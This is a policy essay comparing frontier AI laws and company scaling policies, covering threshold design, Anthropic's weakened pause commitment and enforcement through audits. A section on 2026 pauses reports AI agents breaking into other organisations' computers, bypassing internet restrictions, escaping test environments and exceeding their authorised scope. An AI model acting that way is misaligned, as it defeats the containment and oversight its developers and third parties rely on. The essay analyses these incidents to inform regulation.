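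An unusual weakness of the study is that Claude models did both the first coding of all 710 entries and the repeat codings that tested its reliability. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study. Zhu reviewed many of the decisions but had also written the coding rules and had a hypothesis to test, and no second person coded the commitments independently. Zhu published the texts and codes so that others can check them.

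The AI coders agreed well on whether a change was material and on its direction, but much less on whether the company had announced it fully or only partially. This disagreement matters most for the lenient measure, which fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed entries. The strict measure fell only from 67% to 64%. Nobody has made a similar count for another industry's safety documents, so it is hard to tell whether AI companies are unusually opaque.

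A simple remedy for silent changes is to publish a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic published one for five of its revisions, but not for the largest, version 3.0. California requires a developer to justify a material change, and the EU code requires a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, but a general summary can satisfy either rule. Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

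### What replaced Anthropic's pause

Supporters of scaling policies have praised Anthropic's original promise to pause more than any other commitment, but Anthropic weakened it in stages. In October 2024 the company wrote that if it could not put its level 3 safeguards in place immediately, it would act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime. Zhu classifies this as a silent weakening. Anthropic could reply that the temporary measures had to give the same level of assurance as the full safeguards. Until early 2026 it still promised to pause training a more capable model if its security was not good enough.

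Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) ended that promise. For each capability threshold, it now lists what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do, alongside what the company thinks the whole industry should do. The gap between the two grows as the models become more dangerous.

At the lowest threshold, where a model could help people with a basic science education make a known kind of biological or chemical weapon, the gap between Anthropic's plans and its recommendation for the industry is small. Anthropic says it will keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones. It also expects to meet the recommendation, which is to make a strong argument that small groups will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

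The highest threshold concerns models that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. For these models, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that the model could not cause a catastrophe, whether acting on its own or used by people backed by a leading state or by the developer's own chief executive. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, extensive logging of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and public risk reports with outside review. These commitments are substantial, but Anthropic could meet all of them and still be unable to make the argument it recommends.

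Anthropic explains the split as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

A duty to delay survives in two situations, both involving models at the highest threshold:

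- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has such a model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Every competitor is careful.** If there is strong evidence that all the competitors who have such a model, or soon will, can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

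If three companies were about to build such a model at the same time, two of them careful and one reckless, neither duty would apply, because Anthropic would not be ahead and not every competitor would be careful. A pause would set Anthropic back most in this situation, which may also be the most dangerous one. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

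The new policy is stricter about explaining decisions. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models. If it goes ahead with a risky model partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must describe how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. When that reasoning is a major factor in the decision, the company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

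Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing even when neither duty to delay applied. Later that month it gave the Trust power to approve the outside reviewers and to request extra reviews. In May it rewrote the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. A model now crosses the threshold if it can replace scarce expert specialists, which looks harder to meet than the February standard of being able to "significantly help" a moderately resourced team.

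Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest in Zhu's collection, took effect on 8 July and changed the threshold for automated AI research for the second time in five months. Under the February version, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of past AI progress into one. A model now crosses it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Using AI tools to keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed does not count. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been hard to define in practice.

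These changes affect the duty to delay, which applies only to models that cross this threshold. A state that had written the February definition into law would, by the summer, have been enforcing a test that its author had already replaced twice.

### A failed template, or a reason to have a law

Critics can fairly treat this history as a failure of the template. METR designed scaling policies so that a developer would stop if it found a danger it could not control. Anthropic had the highest-scoring policy in the SaferAI study, yet it removed the general promise to stop before any rival had forced the choice. If even this company would not keep the promise, legislators who copy company policies may be copying commitments that companies keep only while doing so is easy.

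Anthropic sees the same history as a collective action problem. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers, decide which of them must argue that their systems are safe, and judge whether those arguments are good enough.

Other policies also show signs of competitive pressure. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable protection. Stelling and colleagues found a similar clause in Anthropic's policy before version 3.0. The earlier promises therefore always depended at least partly on what rivals did. This fits Anthropic's explanation, but it also means that the template allowed exceptions from early on.

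Competition doesn't explain every retreat. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define level 4 before training a level 3 model, because it had found that dangerous capabilities did not divide clearly into levels. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its level 3 security had to stop, arguing that the dangers at that level did not require protection against such insiders. It had also started running full assessments less often, because testing every three months left its staff too little time to improve the tests.

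Those reasons may be sound, but a law binding every developer would not have removed any of these difficulties. Anthropic would still have struggled to define level 4. A legal duty might have made it work harder on the definition, or made it follow a rule it thought was mistaken.

Both readings imply that voluntary promises to stop are unreliable. If the critics are right, legislators should start from the safety rules of other industries, as SaferAI did, but if Anthropic is right, they could start from its recommendations to the industry, which are stricter than its own commitments. Those recommendations depend on what counts as "a strong argument", which Anthropic acknowledges developers may interpret very differently. A law based on them would therefore need to give an official or an independent evaluator the authority to reject a weak argument, which SB 53 does not do.

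Experience under SB 53 cannot show whether companies keep firmer commitments when their rivals have the same legal duty, because the law still lets each developer loosen its own framework. Zhu found that the share of silent changes was slightly higher after the law took effect (67%) than before (60%), but eight revisions are too few to show that the law had any influence.

### The pauses of 2026

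OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in the summer of 2026 after their AI systems broke into other organisations' computers during tests. It matters whether a written policy required them to stop, because a policy that plays no part in such decisions is a poor model for law.

One pause fits a written rule fairly well. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, August 2026). OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development at that level, so a reader of the framework would have expected OpenAI to stop work that lacked them.

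The other pauses look more like responses to events. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that OpenAI had paused most other training and tool use by its most capable models after an AI agent got around internet restrictions during training that month. Containment failures prompted these decisions, rather than tests showing that a model had crossed a new capability threshold.

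Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Neither of the duties to delay in Anthropic's July policy covers a security failure of this kind. A sentence added to the policy in April allowed such a pause but did not require one. An earlier version promised internal procedures for incidents, including pausing training, but the July policy does not. SB 53 does require Anthropic to describe, in a separate compliance framework, how it responds to incidents.

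OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). OpenAI may have applied its framework, or its executives may have made a separate judgement. Most thresholds in company policies concern a model's capabilities rather than whether it acts without permission, which was the problem here.

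These decisions count somewhat against the view that competition makes stopping impossible. Two rivals each gave up weeks of work, and one gave up a release, though no law made the other do the same. SB 53 would not have required any of this. But both companies had just had embarrassing incidents, and losing a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause in Anthropic's first policy.

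The pauses suggest a legal trigger that most scaling policies lack. A law could require a developer to stop the affected work after a serious escape or break-in, and to restart only after finding and correcting the cause. An inspector can establish whether a model broke into another company's computers much more easily than whether it would "significantly help" a would-be weapon-maker. Because such a rule would apply only after something had gone wrong, it could supplement capability thresholds but not replace them.

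## Which developers a threshold catches and misses

These duties, from publishing a framework to stopping work after a break-in, bind only the developers that the law covers. Legislators can't tell in advance whose models could cause a catastrophe, so they decide whom to cover by something easier to measure, such as computing power or money. Whatever measure they choose will catch some harmless developers and miss some dangerous ones.

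California calls the models it covers "frontier models", while the EU calls its top tier "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Institute for Law & AI, in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, warns that such terms do not mean the same thing. A model can fall into the EU's category without falling into California's.

### What each test measures

Most frontier laws use training compute as the first test of which developers they cover. Caputo (2025) gives three reasons for using it. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data, takes so many chips that regulators can track which companies are scaling it up. Compute also roughly predicts how capable the model will be. A developer knows how much compute it plans to use, so it can tell before training starts whether the law will apply.

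The developers of the leading closed models of 2026 do not publish how much compute they used in training, so researchers have to estimate it. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. CSIS inferred that in practice SB 53 would cover only those two companies. Yet Anthropic has written a compliance framework for SB 53, which suggests that it considers itself covered. The public estimates are therefore a poor guide to which companies the law covers.

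Legislators also have to decide which operations count toward a compute threshold. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists some difficult cases: a training run may fail and restart from an earlier point, a developer may use one model to write training data for another, or a model may keep learning after its release. In another case, an AI system covered by the law discovers a more efficient design, and a later model built on that design might need too little compute to be covered.

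*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could game a compute threshold if the rules left out repeated computations and abandoned branches of training. Suppose a developer uses 1.1×10^26 operations in all, including 8×10^24 on restarted runs and 5×10^24 on generating data. If the rules let it leave those out, its total falls to 9.7×10^25, which is below a threshold of 10^26.

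SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count the computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Neither counts the computing power a model uses to answer questions, which Ball and Ramakrishnan thought in 2025 was likely to contribute as much to a frontier model's abilities as training did.

Revenue is a better indicator of whether a company can afford to comply than of whether its models are dangerous. Regulators can check it against the company's accounts. This is harder if the threshold covers only revenue from AI, because a company that sells advertising and cloud services has to decide how much of its revenue came from AI. A revenue threshold also misses a laboratory that sells nothing, however powerful its models are.

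A test based on research spending can catch that laboratory, but companies have some freedom to decide which salaries and chips count as AI research. The FRONTIER Act limits this freedom by counting money spent on AI development regardless of how the company records it for accounting or tax purposes. It also counts spending on security and evaluation, so a developer could in principle move into a stricter tier by hiring more safety testers.

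A threshold based on measured capability is closer to what legislators care about, but the model has to be tested before anyone knows whether the law applies. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if a dangerous result brings developers under regulation, they have a reason not to look for one. They add that dangerous abilities are likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. Much of the value of a frontier law also comes from finding out what models can do, so it makes little sense to require that knowledge before the law applies.

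Finally, an official can designate a particular model. Designation works for a model of any size, and a developer cannot avoid it by adjusting its accounts. But the official must first learn that the model exists and gather enough evidence to justify the decision.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball's paper with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, written before Ball joined the Trump administration, proposes that frontier law apply to large AI developers as companies. Its sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, though the figure is only an illustration. The paper estimated that five to ten American firms were producing frontier systems. Ball's later bargain over state laws relied on spending and user numbers.

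Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug companies, since a model's safety depends on continuous monitoring, security and staff conduct. A regulator can approve a drug once, because a pill already on the shelf rarely becomes more dangerous through something its maker does later. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank manages itself badly, so regulators supervise the whole bank.

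Some dangers don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal an algorithm that lets it train powerful models. An employee might sabotage a developer's systems for detecting dangerous behaviour. Or a developer might own one model that can act independently but knows little biology, and a weaker one that has learned from dangerous biological data. Each model could look acceptable in its own assessment, even if the two might not be acceptable together.

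Supervising the company also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly retrain models, combine them and connect them to other software. Under SB 53, a developer has to decide whether a change is substantial enough to require a new transparency report. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that developers report at fixed intervals on new capabilities anywhere in the company, and file extra reports for major decisions in between.

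A law can choose which companies to cover separately from what it requires of them. Under SB 53, the compute used for one model makes its developer a frontier developer, but parts of the safety framework, such as internal governance, concern the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this mix of model-based and company-wide rules a sensible intermediate step, although it still has the problems of counting compute.

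A developer might try to avoid a spending test by dividing its research among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat related companies as one for some purposes in banking, labour and bankruptcy law. They add that such a split would be obvious because there are so few firms at the frontier. But whether a law catches the split also depends on how it defines related companies. SB 53 adds together the revenue of companies under common control, "directly or indirectly". The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate mentions only control through an intermediary, so read literally, it might leave out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly.

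A law about companies can cover models they never sell. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU's AI Act may also cover models a company never releases to the public.

### Four tests, four developers

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* gives the EU's test for systemic risk as of 27 July 2026. A general-purpose model meets the test if suitable evaluations show that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the test or learning that it will, and may argue that the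 model should not be classed as having systemic risk. CSIS puts the threshold for the EU's basic duties, on documentation and copyright, at 10^23 operations.

SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the EU figure. In AGORA's copy of the law, a developer is covered once it starts training a model above that threshold, and the $500 million revenue test for the heavier duties uses revenue from the previous calendar year.

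Anthropic's June 2026 proposal uses the EU's compute figure but covers only developers that also have over $500 million a year in AI revenue, an amount that would rise with inflation, or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, also starts above 10^26, though its text prints this as "10✖26", presumably by mistake. Its upper tiers are based on the previous 36 months rather than one year. A large frontier developer must have had both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending during that period. For a very large one, the corresponding amounts are $5 billion and $10 billion.

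The table applies these tests to four invented developers. It assumes that each developer's revenue and spending have stayed constant for the last three years, and that all its revenue comes from AI. The giant spends $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and the mid-size firm and the start-up spend $400 million each. The fourth developer, which makes a distilled model (a small model trained to imitate a larger one), spends $10 million and has revenue of $5 million. The compute figures include all the compute that counts under each law, and the Commission has designated none of the models.

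| Developer | EU AI Act | SB 53 | Anthropic's 2026 proposal | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant: 3×10^26 FLOP, $20 billion revenue | Systemic-risk duties | Heavier duties | Covered | Very large developer |
| Mid-size firm: 3×10^25 FLOP, $600 million revenue | Systemic-risk duties | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Open-weight start-up: 2×10^26 FLOP, $50 million revenue | Systemic-risk duties | Lighter duties | Not covered | Large developer |
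| Small distilled model: 5×10^24 FLOP | Basic duties | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

All four tests cover the giant, and only the EU places any duties on the maker of the distilled model. The tests differ on the mid-size firm and the start-up. Anthropic's proposal would cover the mid-size firm but not the start-up, although the start-up used nearly seven times as much compute and anyone can download its model. The FRONTIER Act would instead cover the start-up and leave out the mid-size firm.

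The start-up spends $1.2 billion on research over three years, which puts it in the FRONTIER Act's second tier. If it spent $300 million a year, the total would be $900 million and it would drop to the first tier, with no duty to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor. Anthropic's proposal would not apply to the start-up unless it spent more than $1 billion in a single year. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause would cover neither the start-up nor the mid-size firm.

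Small differences in how a threshold is worded can change which duties apply to a laboratory with no customers. Suppose it has used 3×10^26 operations and spends $2 billion a year on research. Anthropic's proposal covers it because its spending is enough even without revenue. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act give it only the lighter duties because it has no revenue. If legislators worry about what a company might build, they have little reason to wait for revenue before imposing the heavier duties.

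The last row would change if officials counted the compute used to train the larger model that the small one imitated. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* favours counting compute for such "teacher" models and reports that the European Commission did too. If the teacher took 2×10^25 operations to train, counting all of them would push the distilled model over the EU's presumption threshold. SB 53 counts compute used for changes that a developer makes to an earlier model, but does not specify whether training on another model's answers is such a change.

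CSIS reports that an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute. The provision would have missed equally powerful small models made by another method, and legislators removed it.

### Whether small models can be as dangerous

In his SB 1047 veto message, quoted by CSIS, Governor Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than those the bill targeted. Specialised models can also be large, and the laws treat large and small ones differently.

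SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do not cover specialised models. Both define a frontier model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A model trained only on genetic sequences and able only to design proteins or viruses would fall outside both laws, even if it took 10^27 operations to train. The EU's systemic-risk rules also apply only to general-purpose models. Lowering the compute threshold would not cover specialised models, so legislators who share Newsom's worry about them would have to change the definition or write a separate rule.

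The evidence about small general-purpose models is better. In September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released o1, which uses extra computing power to reason before it answers, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that o1-mini could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and that the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. A few months later, the small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects. A developer can also run hundreds of small models together, which no training threshold accounts for.

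Other developers caught up quickly too. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight reasoning model R1 in January 2025, four months after o1. R1 reportedly cost only $6 million, although CSIS notes that the whole programme behind it seems to have cost much more.

These examples support Newsom's objection, but they are from 2024 and 2025 and mostly concern mathematics and coding. A small model that does well at mathematics may be much worse than a large one at planning a long attack or guiding someone through laboratory work. One company's quick success in copying a method also doesn't show how far open models as a group trail closed ones in late 2026.

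How long a threshold stays useful depends on how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 2×10^26 operations, and better methods cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year. After one year, a developer could reach the same ability with about 7×10^25 operations, below SB 53's threshold. After three years, it would need about 7×10^24, which is also below the EU's presumption threshold. If the compute needed only halved each year, it would stay above the EU threshold for more than four years. The two-thirds rate is an assumption, and developers' secrecy about compute makes the true rate hard to measure.

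In either case the large model comes first. Its developer has to test it and publish the results, which gives governments some time to prepare before cheaper models match it. A threshold can therefore be useful even though small models eventually become dangerous, provided that the tests reveal the danger and somebody acts on the warning. California's legislators acknowledged this limit in SB 53's findings, where they wrote that smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation might then be needed.

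Ball and Ramakrishnan also concede that if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, regulating the largest companies would be necessary but not enough. They say they have no very good answer for the rest of the problem. Strict limits on who may own or use a powerful model would threaten personal liberty, and might not work without close cooperation between countries. They would instead spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure. Anthropic's proposal likewise has a second part on making biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out, wherever the attacker got the model.

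### Moving the line

Some laws allow their thresholds to be updated, because a fixed number will go out of date. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds itself to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The department must consider how easily a developer can tell in advance whether the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. With a compute threshold, a developer can easily tell in advance, but the answer is hard for outsiders to verify.

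The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary of Commerce raise its thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The bill directs the Under Secretary to set thresholds that include the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, but if a model trained with 10^25 operations became dangerous, the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to include it. Raising the thresholds helps companies that are no longer at the frontier, but it worsens the problem Newsom raised, that smaller models may also be dangerous.

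In Europe, too, much of the pressure has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026 the Commission included a review of the threshold in its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon exceed the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. The legal threshold was still 10^25 in late July.

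Raising the EU's compute threshold would exempt some developers whose models are no longer exceptional. It would also make the Commission rely more on designation to catch dangerous models below the threshold. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* explains that designation is meant to complement the threshold for such models. When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission can consider its number of parameters, the quality or size of its training data, and whether it handles text, images or other material, according to Prighter's copy of *Annex XIII*.

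Designation answers Newsom's objection better than any fixed number, because the Commission could apply it to the hypothetical distilled model without covering thousands of harmless ones. California considered a weaker provision for SB 53 but dropped it. CSIS describes a draft that would have required the attorney general to send the legislature a proposal after finding that smaller developers might create substantial catastrophic risk. The legislature would still have had to pass a law before those developers counted as large.

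The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to replace fixed numbers with a changing definition, based on dangerous capabilities, that the federal testing body CAISI would develop with industry. It points out that the EU already defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Such a comparison keeps the law focused on the frontier, but it misses small models that reach the same capabilities later. A model that can help someone make a pathogen in 2026 will still be able to in 2029, and a test for that ability would catch it even if it is far behind the most advanced models by then.

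A workable law could use compute or spending to decide who must test, and capability to decide which safeguards must follow. Large developers could not escape the law by avoiding the tests, and officials could designate a smaller developer when outside evidence justified it. The law would then be most likely to miss small developers that nobody had thought to examine.

### Open-weight models

None of the four tests exempts a developer for publishing its model's weights. The start-up in the table counts as a frontier developer in California whether it sells access to its model or gives it away. The FRONTIER Act also lists the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification, if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that first offered a model through its own website and later published the weights might therefore have to report on it twice.

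The EU eases documentation duties for open models. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a news report on enforcement of the AI Act, explains that this relief does not extend to models with systemic risk. Developers of open models must still have a copyright policy and summarise their training data.

People who modify a downloaded model are harder to reach. SB 53 applies to a developer that has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. Somebody who downloads the start-up's model and spends $10,000 removing its safeguards uses far less than that. SB 1047 would have covered a modification only if it cost at least $10 million. The law can make the start-up consider the danger before it publishes the weights, but nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Designating an open model after its release is therefore much less useful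 than designating a closed one, whose developer can still add safeguards.

### Which harms count

The harms a law covers also affect which developers it ought to reach. The American definition requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Earlier state bills required 100 deaths, according to CSIS. Because the harm must come from one incident, a thousand separate frauds of $2 million each, committed with a model's help, would not meet the definition, although the victims would lose $2 billion.

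Whether a harm counts depends on its cause as well as its size. SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a criminal directs at every step falls outside that clause. The FRONTIER Act closes this gap by including help with a "cyber weapon" if that help is not publicly available. It also drops SB 53's requirement that help with other weapons be "expert-level". But it excludes falls in share prices from property damage, so a model that caused a stock market crash and no other damage would not qualify.

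Anthropic's 2026 proposal refers to SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk but has its own list of dangers, which includes cyber operations and automated research. Legislators who adopted both the definition and the list would have to reconcile them, because a developer might test for human-directed hacking that the definition did not cover.

The European list of risks is longer. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission expects developers of the most advanced models to address harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, as well as weapons, loss of control and cyber offence. A single death is enough to meet the EU's definition of a serious incident, as CSIS describes it, because the definition has no 50-victim minimum.

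| Event involving a covered model | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses it to write malware that does $2 billion of damage | Probably not a catastrophic risk | Counts, if the help was not publicly available | Counts |
| It escapes its developer's control and does $2 billion of damage | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| It manipulates millions of voters | Does not count | Does not count | Counts |
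| It contributes to one user's death | Does not count | Does not count | Reportable as a serious incident |

Developers have a clearer task under the American definition, because they can build tests around a few kinds of attack. Developers in Europe must also assess harms that are harder to measure, and they might reasonably disagree about when persuasion becomes manipulation, or how many people a model must mislead before the risk is systemic. But the American laws would not require developers to look for the risk that a model distorts an election, which would be a serious public harm even if nobody died and no property was damaged.

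Training compute is also a poorer guide to these wider harms. It gives some indication of whether a model could help design a weapon, but how much manipulation a model causes depends largely on how many people use it. A companion chatbot with 30 million users could run on a model trained with 5×10^24 operations, below every frontier threshold in the first table. Recital 111 allows the EU's thresholds to reflect the number of users a model may affect, and the Commission can designate a model for its impact as well as its capabilities. If an American legislature added manipulation to its definition of catastrophe but kept the 10^26 test, its law would still not cover that chatbot.

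## Whether the rules can be enforced

A law achieves little by covering developers above a threshold if nobody can make them comply. Enforcement requires a duty clear enough that people can tell when it has been broken, someone who can discover a breach, an official with the power to act, and a penalty large enough to influence the company's decisions.

### Why a vague promise is safer

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so the developer writes many of the rules that the state will enforce against it. Suppose one developer promises to test its models for hacking ability at least every three months, and another promises to test them "periodically, as appropriate". If both go five months without testing, the first has broken its framework and could face a penalty, while the second probably hasn't broken its own, although it took the same risk. Developers therefore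 have good reason to word their commitments vaguely.

Even a precise promise can be disputed. Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 allows fines for each violation of a company's own framework, but that it is still "legally unclear" what counts as a violation. If a developer skips a promised test on four models, the state might count one violation or four.

The scored policies are loosely worded. They also tend to promise that the company will develop safeguards later and to leave unclear who makes the final decision. Companies wrote these policies before SB 53 took effect, so the law didn't cause the vagueness, but it gives companies a reason to keep them vague.

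Anthropic limits its legal exposure by keeping its Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It says the RSP may go beyond the law or differ from it. The compliance framework describes how the company tests for and reduces the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and how it secures model weights and responds to incidents.

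One reasonable argument for this separation is that if every sentence in the RSP could lead to a fine, Anthropic would probably publish fewer ambitious ones, and outsiders would learn less about what it thinks developers should do. But SB 53's duty to follow the compliance framework does not cover promises that appear only in the RSP. The law therefore guards against a company quietly abandoning a promise only if the company chose to put it in the framework, and readers of the RSP may not realise that the law treats the two documents differently.

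Legislators could reduce the reward for writing vague frameworks by setting minimum content. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives lists nine subjects for a framework and requires the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write minimum requirements for them. The list alone would not help much, since a company can cover every subject vaguely. The regulations could require a maximum interval between tests, or a named executive who decides on releases. They could also pair each danger sign with a measurable standard for the safeguard, as Stelling and colleagues recommend. Anthropic also wants minimum standards, but only "flexible, lightweight" ones, which may not be specific enough for an official to enforce.

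Under a reasonableness standard, which Anthropic suggested in 2024 and SB 1047 would have imposed, a court would judge what the developer did as well as what it had promised. The company that tested "as appropriate" could still lose, despite its vague wording, if a five-month gap was careless. But courts have almost no earlier cases on frontier models to guide them, so a developer could not be sure in advance how much testing was enough.

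Zhu's proposal for an itemised list of revisions addresses the narrower problem of developers loosening their promises without announcing it. A general justification would satisfy SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. If the law required a list instead, an official could compare the old and new texts and treat any missing item as a breach. Developers could still weaken their frameworks, but they would have to disclose the changes.

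### Finding out about a breach

Regulators depend heavily on what companies tell them, and companies don't always know what their own systems have done. In November 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments, the European Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that both companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

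A stricter reporting deadline would not fix this, because the countdown starts only when the company notices something. OpenAI has asked California to close part of the gap. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security.

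Outside checkers could find breaches that a company misses or prefers not to report. Illinois's yearly audits start in January 2028, and the auditors will have to report any violations they find.

The FRONTIER Act would create a similar yearly audit for large developers. The auditor would see unredacted documents, interview staff and inspect systems, then report whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its framework. The auditor would also describe any material departures, the developer's reasons for them, and how well the developer's internal controls worked. The developer would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

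These audits could be less useful to the government because the bill entitles the attorney general, who would bring any lawsuit, only to a redacted copy of the report. The Under Secretary would receive the full version. The developer could also forbid auditors to take notes or remove documents. Such restrictions protect trade secrets and model weights, but they make it harder for an auditor to prove a finding that the company disputes.

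An audit of this kind is also only as good as the framework. If a developer promises to test "as appropriate", an auditor cannot find that it broke the promise. A licensed verifier could criticise the promise itself, but only very large developers would need one.

To get a licence, a verifier would have to show the Under Secretary its testing methods, its staff's qualifications and its independence from the AI industry. It would then report on the developer at least every six months. The government and the developer would receive each report at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to get the findings softened before the government saw them. After the developer replied, the verifier would have seven days to say whether the planned corrections were adequate. It would also have seven days to report any new information that undermined an earlier favourable finding. It would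 have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

### Who checks the checkers

The developer would choose and pay both the auditor and the verifier, so it could shop around for lenient ones. Few companies are large enough to need a verifier under the bill, so a verifier could lose much of its income if one client left. That risk could affect its judgement even if nobody offered a bribe.

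The bill bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other. It also bars developers from linking an auditor's pay to the result. The Under Secretary would write conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers and require them to disclose their funding. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings, and would have to revoke its licence if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards. A verifier could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended a correction that the developer failed to make, which gives verifiers a strong reason to document the problems they find.

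These provisions still would not prevent a developer from replacing a strict verifier with a more lenient one when the contract ends. Anthropic suggests that the government assign evaluators at random in high-stakes cases, which would prevent this. Auditors need more attention than verifiers because the bill requires auditors to show competence but not to hold a licence, so a developer would have more of them to choose from.

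Expertise may be harder to secure than independence. Many of the people best able to judge a frontier model have worked for the companies that build them, so strict independence rules shrink an already small pool. The bill lets verifiers hire subcontractors for specialist work, under the same conflict-of-interest rules, and lets the Under Secretary consult expert panels on particular dangers. Congress's audit office would report every year on how many verifiers existed, whether they could meet demand, and how independent they were.

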